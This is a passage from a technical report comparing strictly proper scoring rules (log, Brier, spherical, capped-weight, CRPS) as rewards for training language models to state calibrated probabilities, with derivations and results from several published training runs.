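outside that range. The reward itself needs no clipping. This score is a derivation from the general construction, and there seems to be no published training run that uses exactly this cap.

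Integrating the weight gives the payment if the event happens:

- ln ε + k − W[(ε − q) − (ε² − q²)/2] for q below ε
- ln q + k for q from ε to 1 − ε
- −W(1 − q)²/2 for q above 1 − ε

The constant k = −ln(1 − ε) − ε/(2(1 − ε)) joins the pieces, and is about 0.0005 when ε = 0.001. If the event doesn't happen, 1 − q replaces q.

The worst score is half the total weight with a minus sign,

−[ln((1 − ε)/ε) + 1/(1 − ε)],

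or about −7.9 when ε = 0.001. The next table compares the scores for an event that happens.

| Probability stated | Log | Report clipped | Weight capped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 0.0005 | −7.60 | −6.91 | −7.41 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | −6.91 | −7.81 |
| 0 | −∞ | −6.91 | −7.91 |

This score's maximum penalty is one point higher than with clipping, but the score is strictly proper at every probability. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.02% chance loses 0.00002 on average by reporting 0 instead of 0.02%, and 0.0003 by reporting 0.1%. These losses are tiny, but they favour honesty, whereas clipping gives all three reports the same score.

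Capping the weight also preserves some of the training signal that clipping removes. In the earlier example of four forecasts of 0.96 and four of 0.999 on a coin flip, with ε = 0.05, the 0.999 forecasts have an average advantage of −0.91 under the pure log score, −0.20 with the capped weight, and zero with clipped reports. For a sigmoid classifier that gives 99.99% on a coin flip, with ε = 0.001, the slope in the logit is −0.50 under the pure log score, −0.05 with the capped weight, and zero with clipping.

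At ε = ½, the weight is 4 everywhere and the capped score is twice the Brier score, so changing ε moves the score between log and Brier. Dividing the ε = 0.001 version by 7.91 keeps rewards between −1 and 0. Compared with a Brier score in the same range, the rescaled score has 63 times as much weight at 0.1% and about a quarter as much at 50%.

A smoother version takes less code. Mixing the report with 50% makes the log score improper, but mixing the outcome in the same way repairs it. The program computes m = ε + (1 − 2ε)q and pays

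(1 − ε) ln m + ε ln(1 − m)

if the event happens, and ε ln m + (1 − ε) ln(1 − m) if it doesn't. The expected payment is highest when m = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which means q = p. Its worst value is about −6.9 when ε = 0.001. Machine-learning programmers will recognise the mixed outcome as label smoothing.

Tan and colleagues test two rewards that are closely related to the smoothed score above. Differentiating their formulas shows that the weight of Overconfidence-k is proportional to 1/(1 + kc) and that of Underconfidence-k to 1/(1 + k(1 − c)). Each resembles one of the two terms in the log score's weight, 1/c and 1/(1 − c), but stays finite where that term goes to infinity. Adding the two rewards with suitable multipliers gives exactly the smoothed score, with k = (1 − 2ε)/ε, but Tan and colleagues use them separately.

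### Regret on a rare event

Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster reports 0.01%. The regret is 0.0014 under the log score and 0.0000008 under the Brier score. Part of this gap comes from the scores' different scales, which we can adjust for by dividing each regret by the regret for reporting 60% on a coin flip. The resulting ratio is about 1/15 under the log score and 1/12,000 under the Brier score.

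The effect on training depends on what else is in the data. The next table gives the number of rare-event questions needed before the average score advantage of an honest 0.1% forecast over a 0.01% forecast reaches twice its standard error. The middle column assumes the data contains only rare-event questions. The last column is a rough model of mixed data, in which each rare-event question is paired with a coin-flip question whose sampled forecasts are split between 0.6 and 0.7. The noise from that split affects the same parameters.

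| Score | Regret | Rare questions alone | With coin-flip noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 0.0014 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Log, weight capped at ε = 0.001 | 0.0004 | 20,000 | 1.2 million |
| Brier | 0.0000008 | 20,000 | 61 billion |
| Log, report clipped at ε = 0.001 | 0 | never | never |

On rare events alone, the Brier score needs only about twice as many questions as the log score to distinguish the two forecasts, and even the log score needs about eleven of the events to happen. But in mixed training, the Brier score's reward differences on rare events are tiny compared with the noise from ordinary questions. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise as much as the differences.

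A real network can partly separate different kinds of questions, so the last column probably exaggerates the problem. Still, training on the Brier score with a few thousand mixed questions gives a model almost no incentive to learn whether an unlikely event has a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance.

### Decisions that turn on small probabilities

Whether that matters depends on how people use the forecasts. Suppose a town can put up a flood barrier for $500, and a flood without it would cost $1 million. The barrier is worth putting up if the chance of a flood exceeds 500/1,000,000, or 0.05%. If the true chance is 0.1% but the forecast is 0.01%, the town doesn't put up the barrier. It saves $500 but takes on an expected flood loss of $1,000, so it is $500 worse off on average.

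Schervish's method includes all such two-choice problems as special cases. The threshold c is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. A wrong forecast does harm only if c lies between the forecast and the true probability, and the harm, as a share of the preventable loss, is then the distance from c to p. Averaging over thresholds gives the regret,

∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, over c between q and p,

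which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) states as a theorem.

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those between 0.01% and 0.1% receive only 0.09% of the total weight. The log score gives equal weight to equal intervals of log-odds, so that range receives about as much weight as thresholds between 1% and 10%, and so does every further tenfold step towards zero. The log score's weighting suits a forecaster whose users may be deciding about catastrophes. It is less useful if nobody will act differently on a forecast of 0.1% than on one of 0.01%.

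Tan and colleagues apply the same idea to a model answering questions. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.999, the penalty for a wrong answer is 999 times the reward for a right one. Averaging these scores over different values of t gives a proper reward for stated confidence, and the weights in the average determine how much high values of t matter.

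If a model could learn every probability exactly, the choice of weights would not affect its final forecasts, but real models have to compromise. Buja and colleagues found that a simple model that tries to do well at both extremes can classify poorly at both, and they recommend concentrating the weight near the thresholds that matter. They expect this to help less with flexible models. A large language model is flexible, but a short training run may still force similar compromises.

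### Selten's objection and the case for the log score

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) states that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score over another, but several economists and statisticians have argued for a particular one.

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, wanted a way to compare theories that predict experimental results, and objected to the log score's extreme sensitivity to small probabilities. A theory that fits a thousand observations almost perfectly but gives zero probability to one of them scores minus infinity, which is worse than a uniform guess. He showed that the quadratic score, which is the Brier score up to a constant factor and an added constant, is the only score with four desirable properties.

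One of these properties is neutrality, which requires the regret for reporting q when the truth is p to equal the regret for reporting p when the truth is q. The Brier regret, (q − p)², satisfies this, but the log score's regret does not. Under the log score, reporting 0.01% when the truth is 0.1% gives a regret of 0.0014, while the reverse mistake gives 0.0007. Reporting 0.1% when the truth is zero gives a regret of only 0.001, but the regret for reporting zero when the truth is 0.1% is infinite.

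Defenders of the log score, which Turtel and colleagues credit to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, can argue that this asymmetry reflects how evidence works. The sum of a forecaster's log scores is the logarithm of the probability they gave to everything that happened. The difference between two forecasters' sums is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio by which the observations should change anyone's relative trust in them. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, trust should shift tenfold towards the first. The Brier score separates them only as much as it separates forecasts of 51.8% and 50%, which would justify a shift of less than 4%. The same reasoning supports the log score's infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that happens, because a theory that rules out such an event is false.

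Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, endorses this argument and adds others. Some rest on the log score being the only local one, which matters only with three or more outcomes. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* also builds on that uniqueness. Bickel's other main argument concerns risk-averse people. He scales each score so that certainty in the right answer earns 1 and a uniform guess earns 0, and assumes that people value points according to an exponential utility function. Over a wide range of cases, the largest distortion in their reports is smaller under the log score than under either bounded score, despite the log score's infinite penalties. With a risk tolerance of 1, someone who believes an outcome is 80% likely would report about 64% under the log score, 61% under the quadratic and 60% under the spherical. With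 a risk tolerance of 10, the reports would be between 76% and 77% under all three.

He also cites a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson in which the choice among these scores had little effect on what people reported. Steeper payments had a larger effect and tended to make people give the most likely answer a lower probability.

These results concern human forecasters. A policy gradient follows the average reward, so it is risk-neutral unless the program applies a utility-like curve to the score. Bickel's point that people should find a local score easier to understand doesn't apply to a trained model either.

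The argument from evidence also applies here, most clearly to comparing finished models on a test set. But it doesn't require training with the log score, since a designer can train on one score and evaluate on another.

Friedman argued in 1979 and 1983 that a score should also reward reports closer to the truth by some measure of distance. According to Bickel, Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical scores do this and conjectured that the log score does not, whatever the measure. Nau replied in 1985 that the requirement is hard to justify. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a model's samples during training report 1% and 20%. The 1% forecast is slightly closer and has the higher expected Brier score, with a regret of 0.008 against 0.010. The log score ranks the 20% forecast well ahead, with a regret of 0.037 against 0.144. If users need warning of unlikely events, the log score's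 ranking is more useful.

Selten's objection about sensitivity also applies to trained models, though there the difficulty lies in the data. If all 7,076 questions that Turtel and colleagues trained on had concerned events with a 0.1% chance, about seven of the events would have happened, too few to tell 0.1% from 0.01% reliably. Wrong labels could easily outnumber those seven. A capped weight lets the designer stop increasing the emphasis on small probabilities at about the point where the data can no longer support it, while the honest report remains the only one that maximizes the expected score.

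## Locality and questions with more than two outcomes

Some arguments for the log score rely on locality. A score is local if it depends only on which outcome occurred and the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome, so it doesn't matter how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. On a yes-or-no question every score is local, because a forecaster who gives 70% to rain has to give 30% to no rain.

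Let qᵢ be the probability reported for outcome i, and let y be the outcome that occurs. The scores for any number of outcomes are:

- Log: ln q_y
- Brier: 2q_y − 1 − Σᵢ qᵢ², which is minus the sum of the squared errors on all the outcomes
- Spherical: q_y / √(Σᵢ qᵢ²)

With two outcomes, this Brier score is twice the one in the report's first table. The Brier and spherical scores are non-local because both depend on the sum Σᵢ qᵢ². The next table gives the scores of three forecasts when the first outcome occurs.

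| Forecast | Log | Brier | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.693 | −0.500 | 0.707 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | −0.693 | −0.375 | 0.816 |
| (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) | −0.734 | −0.406 | 0.794 |

The first two forecasts tie under the log score, but the second does better under both bounded scores. Both bounded scores also rank (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) above (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gave the true outcome a higher probability.

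### Why only the log score is local

McCarthy and Savage's geometric account works for any number of outcomes, so every strictly convex function of the forecast gives a strictly proper score. With three or more outcomes, locality rules out almost all of them. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state the theorem for forecasts that give every outcome some probability. In the higher-is-better convention, a local score is strictly proper only if it has the form

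a(y) + λ ln q_y,

where λ is a positive constant. The added term a(y) may differ between outcomes, but the multiplier λ may not.

The proof is short if the score is a smooth function f(q_y). A forecaster with honest probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ expects

p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃).

Moving a tiny amount of probability d from the second outcome to the first changes this by d[p₁f′(q₁) − p₂f′(q₂)]. At the honest report the bracket must be zero, or a small move in one direction would raise the expected score. Therefore

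p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂).

The third outcome takes up whatever probability the first two leave, so x·f′(x) has the same value at any two positive probabilities that add up to less than 1. Its values at 0.3 and 0.8 are also equal, because both equal its value at 0.1. The same argument works for any pair of probabilities between 0 and 1, so x·f′(x) is a constant λ, which gives f(x) = λ ln x plus a constant.

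With two outcomes, the second probability is 1 − x, so the equation only requires x·f′(x) to have the same value at x and 1 − x. The Brier score, with f(x) = −2(1 − x)², satisfies this because x·f′(x) = 4x(1 − x), which is symmetric in x and 1 − x but not constant.

Later papers usually credit the theorem to Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. McCutcheon traces the smooth version to Shuford, Albert and Massengill's 1966 paper on scoring students, and proves that smoothness is unnecessary if the score always rises with the probability given to the outcome that occurred. He also shows that a strictly proper score for yes-or-no questions need not be continuous. His example adds penalties to the Brier score that jump at probabilities of one third and two thirds.

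### What has to give in a bounded score

Since ln q falls without limit as q approaches 0, no score for three or more outcomes can be strictly proper, local and bounded. A floored log score is local and bounded, so the theorem shows that it isn't strictly proper, even without Ye and colleagues' counterexample.

Clipping the report keeps honesty optimal on yes-or-no questions because raising one probability to ε lowers the other to 1 − ε. With many outcomes, a program that only raises each small probability to ε is just setting a minimum score, because the other probabilities stay the same and the total exceeds 1. Dividing every probability by the new total can still leave a slight incentive to report 0. A safe method is to raise the small probabilities to exactly ε and shrink the others by a common factor so that the total is 1. If that pushes another probability below ε, the program raises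 it to ε too and repeats the step. Among all forecasts with no probability below ε, this adjusted version of the honest forecast has the highest expected log score, so no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

Suppose one answer has a 99.5% chance, ten others have 0.05% each, and ε = 0.001. The safe adjustment changes the honest forecast to 99% for the first answer and 0.1% for each of the others. It changes a report of 100% for the first answer to the same forecast, so both reports earn the same score. The adjusted score is no longer local, because the score for the first answer depends on how many of the others the adjustment raised.

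Dawid and colleagues relax locality in another way, by letting the score also depend on the probabilities of an outcome's designated neighbours. Their construction allows a bounded score for three outcomes in a row. Each neighbouring pair that contains the outcome that occurred gets a spherical score, computed from that pair's two probabilities alone, and the total is the sum of these scores. It lies between 0 and 2. Each pair's expected score is highest when the ratio between its two probabilities is correct, and the ratios together determine the forecast, so the total score is strictly proper as long as every reported probability is positive. Scores of this type need the probabilities only up to a common factor, which helps with statistical models whose probabilities are hard to normalise.

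### Is non-locality a defect?

McCutcheon argues that it is, with an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. The outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy's forecast is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Beatrice's is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). They agree about the coin, but Amy thinks the die has a one in three chance of landing six and Beatrice thinks it has a one in two chance. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Beatrice's Brier score is still higher than Amy's, −0.135 against −0.140, because they disagree about the die.

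Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls a score "implausible" if one forecast can give the outcome arbitrarily many times as much probability as another and still score worse. He finds this property in every non-local score he considers. Suppose a question has 50 possible outcomes. One forecast gives the true outcome 10% and a single wrong outcome 90%, while another gives each outcome 2%. The first forecast gives the true outcome five times as much probability, but it scores worse on both the Brier score (−1.62 against −0.98) and the spherical score (0.110 against 0.141).

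Defenders of the bounded scores can reply that the probabilities on wrong outcomes affect what people do. The many-outcome Brier score is the sum of yes-or-no Brier scores, one for each outcome, and each of those averages over the costs of acting on a forecast. Suppose the first of three outcomes occurs. Someone who relied on (0.5, 0.5, 0) prepared needlessly for the second outcome if preparing cost less than half of the loss it would have prevented. Someone who relied on (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) prepared needlessly for two outcomes, but only if preparing cost less than a quarter of the loss. Averaged over the possible costs, the second forecast leads to less total waste, so it gets a better score.

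The ranking on a single outcome also doesn't make the Brier score improper. A forecaster who believes and reports (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores −0.5 whichever of the two possible outcomes occurs. Reporting (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) instead would score −0.375 if the first occurs and −0.875 if the second does, an average of −0.625.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proposed that if two different forecasts earn the same score, their midpoint should earn a better one. The log score fails this condition. For example, the forecasts (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) tie under any reasonable score when the first outcome occurs, so (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) should beat both. McCutcheon answers that moving probability between two false outcomes does not change how close the forecaster is to the truth.

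For comparing finished forecasts as evidence, McCutcheon and Du have the better case, because only a local score ranks forecasts by the probability they gave the actual outcome. The objection matters much less in training, because honesty gives the best average under all three scores. In practice, the scores differ in the advantages they assign after a single outcome. If a group of samples contains equal numbers of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the first outcome occurs, every log advantage is zero, while the Brier advantages are −0.0625 and +0.0625 respectively.

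### Scoring a whole text

The sum Σᵢ qᵢ² takes almost no computation when there are only a few possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues have their model write a probability for each outcome of a prediction-market question, and the program squares and adds a handful of numbers. The sum becomes a problem when the outcome is a piece of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, and computing the Brier or spherical score requires the probability of every one.

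The log score depends only on the probability given to the text that occurred. McCutcheon makes the same point about a knockout tournament with 64 players, which can unfold in 2⁶³ ways. A forecaster gives probabilities for each match as the tournament goes along, and the 63 log scores add up to the log score for the whole tournament. A language model's log score for a reference text is likewise the sum of the log scores for its tokens.

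Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid the sum by scoring each token separately. At each position, the model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so they can apply the Brier or spherical score to these probabilities and add up the scores along the reference text. Each position's score is highest on average when the model's next-token probabilities match those of the data. If they match at every position, multiplying them gives the right probability for every text, so the total score is strictly proper.

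This total differs from the Brier score of the whole text, as an example from McCutcheon shows. One forecaster gives a 1/2 chance of rain in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo. Another gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. Scoring each city with the single-square Brier score and adding the results gives −0.500 for the first forecaster and −0.484 for the second. Scoring the four combinations as one question gives −0.750 and −0.844, which reverses the order. The log scores are −1.386 and −1.322 under both methods.

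Shao and colleagues first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch. On all three datasets, models trained with the log score learned fastest and ended with the best results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. The researchers suggest that the log score's larger gradient early in training helps, and note that the training settings came from earlier work with the log score.

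An untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens about the same probability. The slope of the score with respect to the correct token's logit is then about 1 under the log score, 0.006 under the spherical score and 0.00006 under the Brier score, and the scores finished in that order. An adaptive optimizer would largely cancel this difference in scale if it were uniform, but it varies with the probability the model already gives the correct token. Under the Brier score, the slope for a token at 50% is about 4,000 times as large as for a token at 1 in 32,000. Under the log score, the slope for the token at 50% is half as large as for the other. The Brier score therefore concentrates learning on tokens to which the model already gives substantial probability.

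The bounded scores did better when used only for the last part of training. Shao and colleagues trained models on the log score, then switched to a bounded score without increasing the total number of steps. On English to German translation, BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and to 28.07 with the spherical score. On English to French, it rose from 41.92 to 42.50 with the Brier score and to 42.09 with the spherical score.

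Using the bounded scores to train LLaMA-7B to follow instructions produced larger gains. The model's average BLEU over four translation directions was 17.6 with the log score, 20.9 with the Brier score and 21.0 with the spherical score. For LLaMA-13B, the averages were 20.7, 22.4 and 22.1.

These results measure the quality of the text, not the honesty of the probabilities. In the English-to-German runs, switching to either bounded score improved both bounded scores on the test set but made the log score much worse. The model must have given some reference tokens much lower probabilities than before. The bounded scores barely penalise that, and BLEU doesn't penalise it at all because it compares only the finished translation with the reference.

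Shao and colleagues ran into the same weakness with label smoothing, which trains a model to keep a little probability on every token. Suppose there are 100 labels, the target gives 0.1% to each of the 99 wrong ones, and the model gives them zero. The model's expected log score is minus infinity, but its expected spherical score is 0.9010, against 0.9011 for the target itself, so the spherical score barely rewards smoothing. To strengthen that reward, they added a small log penalty for any label below its target probability. On translations of TED talks, average BLEU after Brier fine-tuning rose from 33.63 without smoothing to 33.80 with ordinary smoothing and 34.49 with the log penalty.

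### A short list of confidence tokens

Another way to keep the sum manageable is to restrict what the model can write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then state its confidence as one of the tokens 0 to 100. The program reads the model's probability for each of the 101 tokens and computes

Σᵢ πᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where πᵢ is the probability of writing i, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training minimises this sum.

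The formula is the average Brier penalty the model would get if it sampled its confidence many times. A policy gradient estimates that average from a few samples, while Li and colleagues compute it exactly and differentiate it. This partly helps when a model writes the same overconfident number in every sample, because the exact gradient still pushes up every better token, in proportion to the probability it already has.

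Li and colleagues prove that the best policy puts all its probability on the token nearest to the true chance of being right. The sum is linear in the πᵢ, so it reaches its highest and lowest values when one token has all the probability. A model that is right 70% of the time should therefore write "70" every time. Because of this linearity, the method would also work with any other strictly proper score in place of the squared error, including a log score with a clipped report.

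They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that set and four others. The table gives the ECE before and after training.

| Model | HotpotQA | Average of five sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 |

Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it had trained on, and its ECE on grade-school mathematics fell only from 0.131 to 0.130. All three models had the same incentive, so the difference must come from how they learned.

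### Estimating the sum by sampling

A program can also estimate Σᵢ qᵢ² without listing the outcomes, by sampling one outcome from the model and using its probability as the estimate. The average of that probability over samples is Σᵢ qᵢ × qᵢ, which is the required sum. Therefore, twice the probability of the reference answer, minus the probability of one sampled answer, minus 1, is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. The reward cₐ − pₐ for choosing among listed options, described earlier, uses the same idea. The spherical score is harder to estimate because it divides by the square root of the sum, and putting a noisy estimate into that formula gives a biased result.

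Sampling solves the computational problem for long texts but leaves a weak signal. A model that gives each of 20 reference tokens a 50% chance gives the whole text a probability of about one in a million. Doubling that probability raises the Brier score by about 0.000002 and the log score by 0.69. Sampling therefore suits short answers, whose probabilities are large enough to affect the Brier score noticeably.

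### When a near miss should count

The Brier and spherical scores treat all wrong outcomes alike. If the outcomes have an order, a designer may want to penalise a distant miss more than a near one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this. For outcomes in m ordered bins, let Fₖ be the total probability reported for bins 1 to k. The penalty is

(1/(m − 1)) Σₖ (Fₖ − 1[y ≤ k])², over k from 1 to m − 1,

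where 1[y ≤ k] is 1 if the outcome falls in bin k or lower and 0 otherwise. Each term is a Brier penalty for the yes-or-no question "is the outcome at most k?". Honest reporting is best for every one of those questions, and their answers determine the whole forecast, so the score is strictly proper. It is also bounded and non-local. With eight bins and the outcome in bin 4, certainty in bin 5 costs 0.14 and certainty in bin 8 costs 0.57.

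CRPS also works for a continuous quantity. Du writes it as the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. A program can estimate both averages from numbers the model samples, so the model doesn't have to state any probabilities.

Du nevertheless objects to CRPS, because a forecast scores best when the outcome lands at its median, even if the forecast gave that value no probability. With three bins and the outcome in the middle one, the forecast (0.5, 0, 0.5) gets a penalty of 0.25, smaller than the 0.32 for (0.8, 0.2, 0), even though only the second gave the true outcome any probability. The first forecast works reasonably well for someone who only needs to know whether a quantity exceeds some threshold, but it badly misleads someone who needs to know whether the middle value is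 possible.

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training with CRPS to training with the Brier score. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how fast a GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) will run relative to a reference version. The model reads the code, reasons briefly and assigns probabilities to eight speedup bins. With accurate forecasts, a search for faster kernels could measure only the most promising candidates.

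Three versions were trained with reinforcement learning. The first received a correctness reward of 1 if the bin it rated most likely was right and 0 otherwise. The other two received the same reward plus a second term, which was 1 minus the CRPS penalty for one version and 1 minus half the summed squared error for the other. The correctness reward is the zero-one score, which is weakly proper, meaning that an honest forecast maximizes the expected score but other forecasts can tie with it. Both added terms are strictly proper, so with either one, only the honest forecast maximizes the expected reward.

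The next table gives the changes from the untrained model on 480 kernels. "Speedup recovered" is the best speedup among the model's top-ranked candidates, as a percentage of the best available. It is averaged over measurement budgets from 1% to 50% of the candidates.

| Reward | Speedup recovered (points) | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | −1.29 | −0.031 |
| Correctness and CRPS | −1.05 | −0.025 |
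| Correctness and Brier | +2.06 | −0.106 |

Khan and colleagues call the result unexpected, since they had assumed that a score that accounts for the bins' order would produce better rankings. The difference in calibration is clear, because the untrained model's ECE of 0.441 varied by only about 0.01 when they sampled its forecasts again. The ranking result is weaker, because the untrained model recovered 82.9% of the available speedup with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three samplings, which is larger than any of the changes.

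The scaling of the rewards may explain the difference in calibration. Suppose two neighbouring bins have chances of 60% and 40%, and the model puts 100% on the more likely one. It loses 0.16 on average under the Brier reward and 0.023 under the CRPS reward, one seventh as much. Both scores were added to a correctness reward of up to 1, so the CRPS version gave the model a much weaker incentive to report uncertainty between neighbouring bins, which is probably the most common kind here. Multiplying the CRPS term by seven would equalise the two incentives for neighbouring bins while still penalising distant misses more than near ones.

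## Training runs that compare the scores

The most direct test of these scores as forecasting rewards is *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, which Turtel and colleagues published in August 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with each of five strictly proper rewards: the log, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). They kept everything else in the set-up the same.

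Each run took 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight sampled forecasts per question. The total of 6,400 questions was less than one full pass through the 7,076 training questions. The program subtracted the group's mean reward, did not divide by the standard deviation, and added no penalty for moving away from the original model. For the test, each model made five forecasts on each of 965 new questions, and the table covers all 4,825 forecasts per model. AUROC here compares events that happened with events that didn't.

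| Trained on | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | −0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | −0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | −0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| Untrained | −0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

All five rewards improved the model. To check whether the gains could be due to the choice of test questions, Turtel and colleagues redrew the questions at random 2,000 times. The 95% interval for the gain in Brier score was 0.012 to 0.030 for the log reward, 0.012 to 0.031 for the Brier reward, and 0.001 to 0.026, barely above zero, for Beta(8,8).

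The differences among the four best models are much smaller. The Brier-trained model's Brier score is 0.0005 better than the log-trained model's, about a fortieth of what either gained from training. The ranking also depends on how many forecasts per question are counted. With one instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model has the best Brier score, the best log score and the lowest ECE.

Of the five trained models, only the log and Brier models did best on the score they trained on. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models each came third on their own score, behind the log and Brier models. The Beta(8,8) model came last on its own score, and on the Beta(2,8) score it did worse than the untrained model. If the incentive alone decided the result, each model would at least be competitive on its own score, so much of the difference must come from how well each reward guides a short training run.

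Beta(8,8) may have done badly because it gives little weight to low probabilities. Its weight is 3.1 at a probability of 50% but only 0.0025 at 10%. Reporting 20% when the true probability is 10% lowers the expected reward about a fortieth as much as reporting 60% when the true probability is 50%. Under the Brier score, the two errors lower it equally. Only 27% of the events in the training data happened, so many honest forecasts must have been low, where this reward penalizes errors only slightly.

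### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. One's forecasts may all be slightly too high, while the other's are right on average but erratic. Turtel and colleagues distinguish these cases with the bias-information-noise (BIN) model, which two of them, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, introduced with others in 2021.

In the BIN model, each event depends on a hidden, normally distributed quantity and happens if that quantity exceeds a threshold. A forecaster receives a signal about the quantity and turns it into a probability. Bias is a constant shift in the signal, information is how closely the signal follows the hidden quantity, and noise is variation in the signal unrelated to the outcome. Fitting the model to the forecasts and outcomes gives an estimate of how much each component contributed to the change in the Brier score.

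The next table gives these contributions as percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier penalty. Positive numbers are improvements. The last column gives the average output length on the test questions, in tokens. The untrained model averaged 663.

| Trained on | From less bias | From less noise | From more information | Output length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 | 454 |
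| Brier | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 | 2,692 |

Under every reward, more than half of the improvement came from reduced bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so the bias was probably a tendency to overestimate. Lowering the untrained model's forecasts might have achieved part of this gain without training.

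The log and Brier rewards both improved the estimated Brier score by about 10% in total. The log-trained model improved by becoming less erratic, while the Brier-trained model improved by getting better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

A simpler calculation that doesn't use the hidden quantity supports the finding about noise. If a model's forecasts for the same question vary at random, taking the median of five should remove some of that variation. Using medians improved the Brier score by 0.0073 for the untrained model, 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0026 for the log-trained model, which suggests that the log-trained model had the least random variation. With medians, the Brier-trained model led on both the Brier score (−0.1610 against −0.1627) and AUROC (0.771 against 0.752).

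The information finding is harder to interpret, because the two models with the largest information gains also wrote the longest outputs. The gains could come from the extra length if longer reasoning extracts more information from the articles in the prompt. It isn't clear why a Brier reward would produce longer outputs than a log reward, since none of the rewards includes a length term.

### Three more runs of each

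The five-way comparison used one run per reward, so some of the differences between rewards may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each.

| Run | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log, seed 1 | −0.1638 | −0.5096 | 0.0336 | 0.7431 |
| Log, seed 2 | −0.1644 | −0.5099 | 0.0312 | 0.7401 |
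| Log, seed 3 | −0.1670 | −0.5184 | 0.0632 | 0.7354 |
| Log, mean | −0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |
| Brier, seed 1 | −0.1682 | −0.5263 | 0.0732 | 0.7331 |
| Brier, seed 2 | −0.1669 | −0.5268 | 0.0589 | 0.7334 |
| Brier, seed 3 | −0.1635 | −0.5195 | 0.0645 | 0.7521 |
| Brier, mean | −0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |

The order on the Brier score reversed, with the log-trained models now ahead by an average of 0.0011, less than the standard error of the difference between the two sets of runs. The Brier reward's advantage in AUROC also disappeared. The first comparison's AUROC of 0.7511 looks like the third Brier seed's, while the other two seeds scored about 0.733.

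The log reward's advantage on the log score was more consistent across runs. All three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained ones, and the average difference of 0.0116 is about three times its standard error. The log-trained models gave the actual outcome about 1.2% more probability, as a geometric average. The difference in ECE is about twice its standard error, but the runs overlap, since the third log seed had a higher ECE than the second Brier seed. Three runs per reward are too few to confirm either difference.

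The BIN analysis showed the same contrast as before. Compared with the log-trained models, the Brier-trained models gained 2.46% from more information but lost 2.28% to noise and 1.19% to bias. This fits the equal AUROCs, because noise worsens the ranking that better information would otherwise improve.

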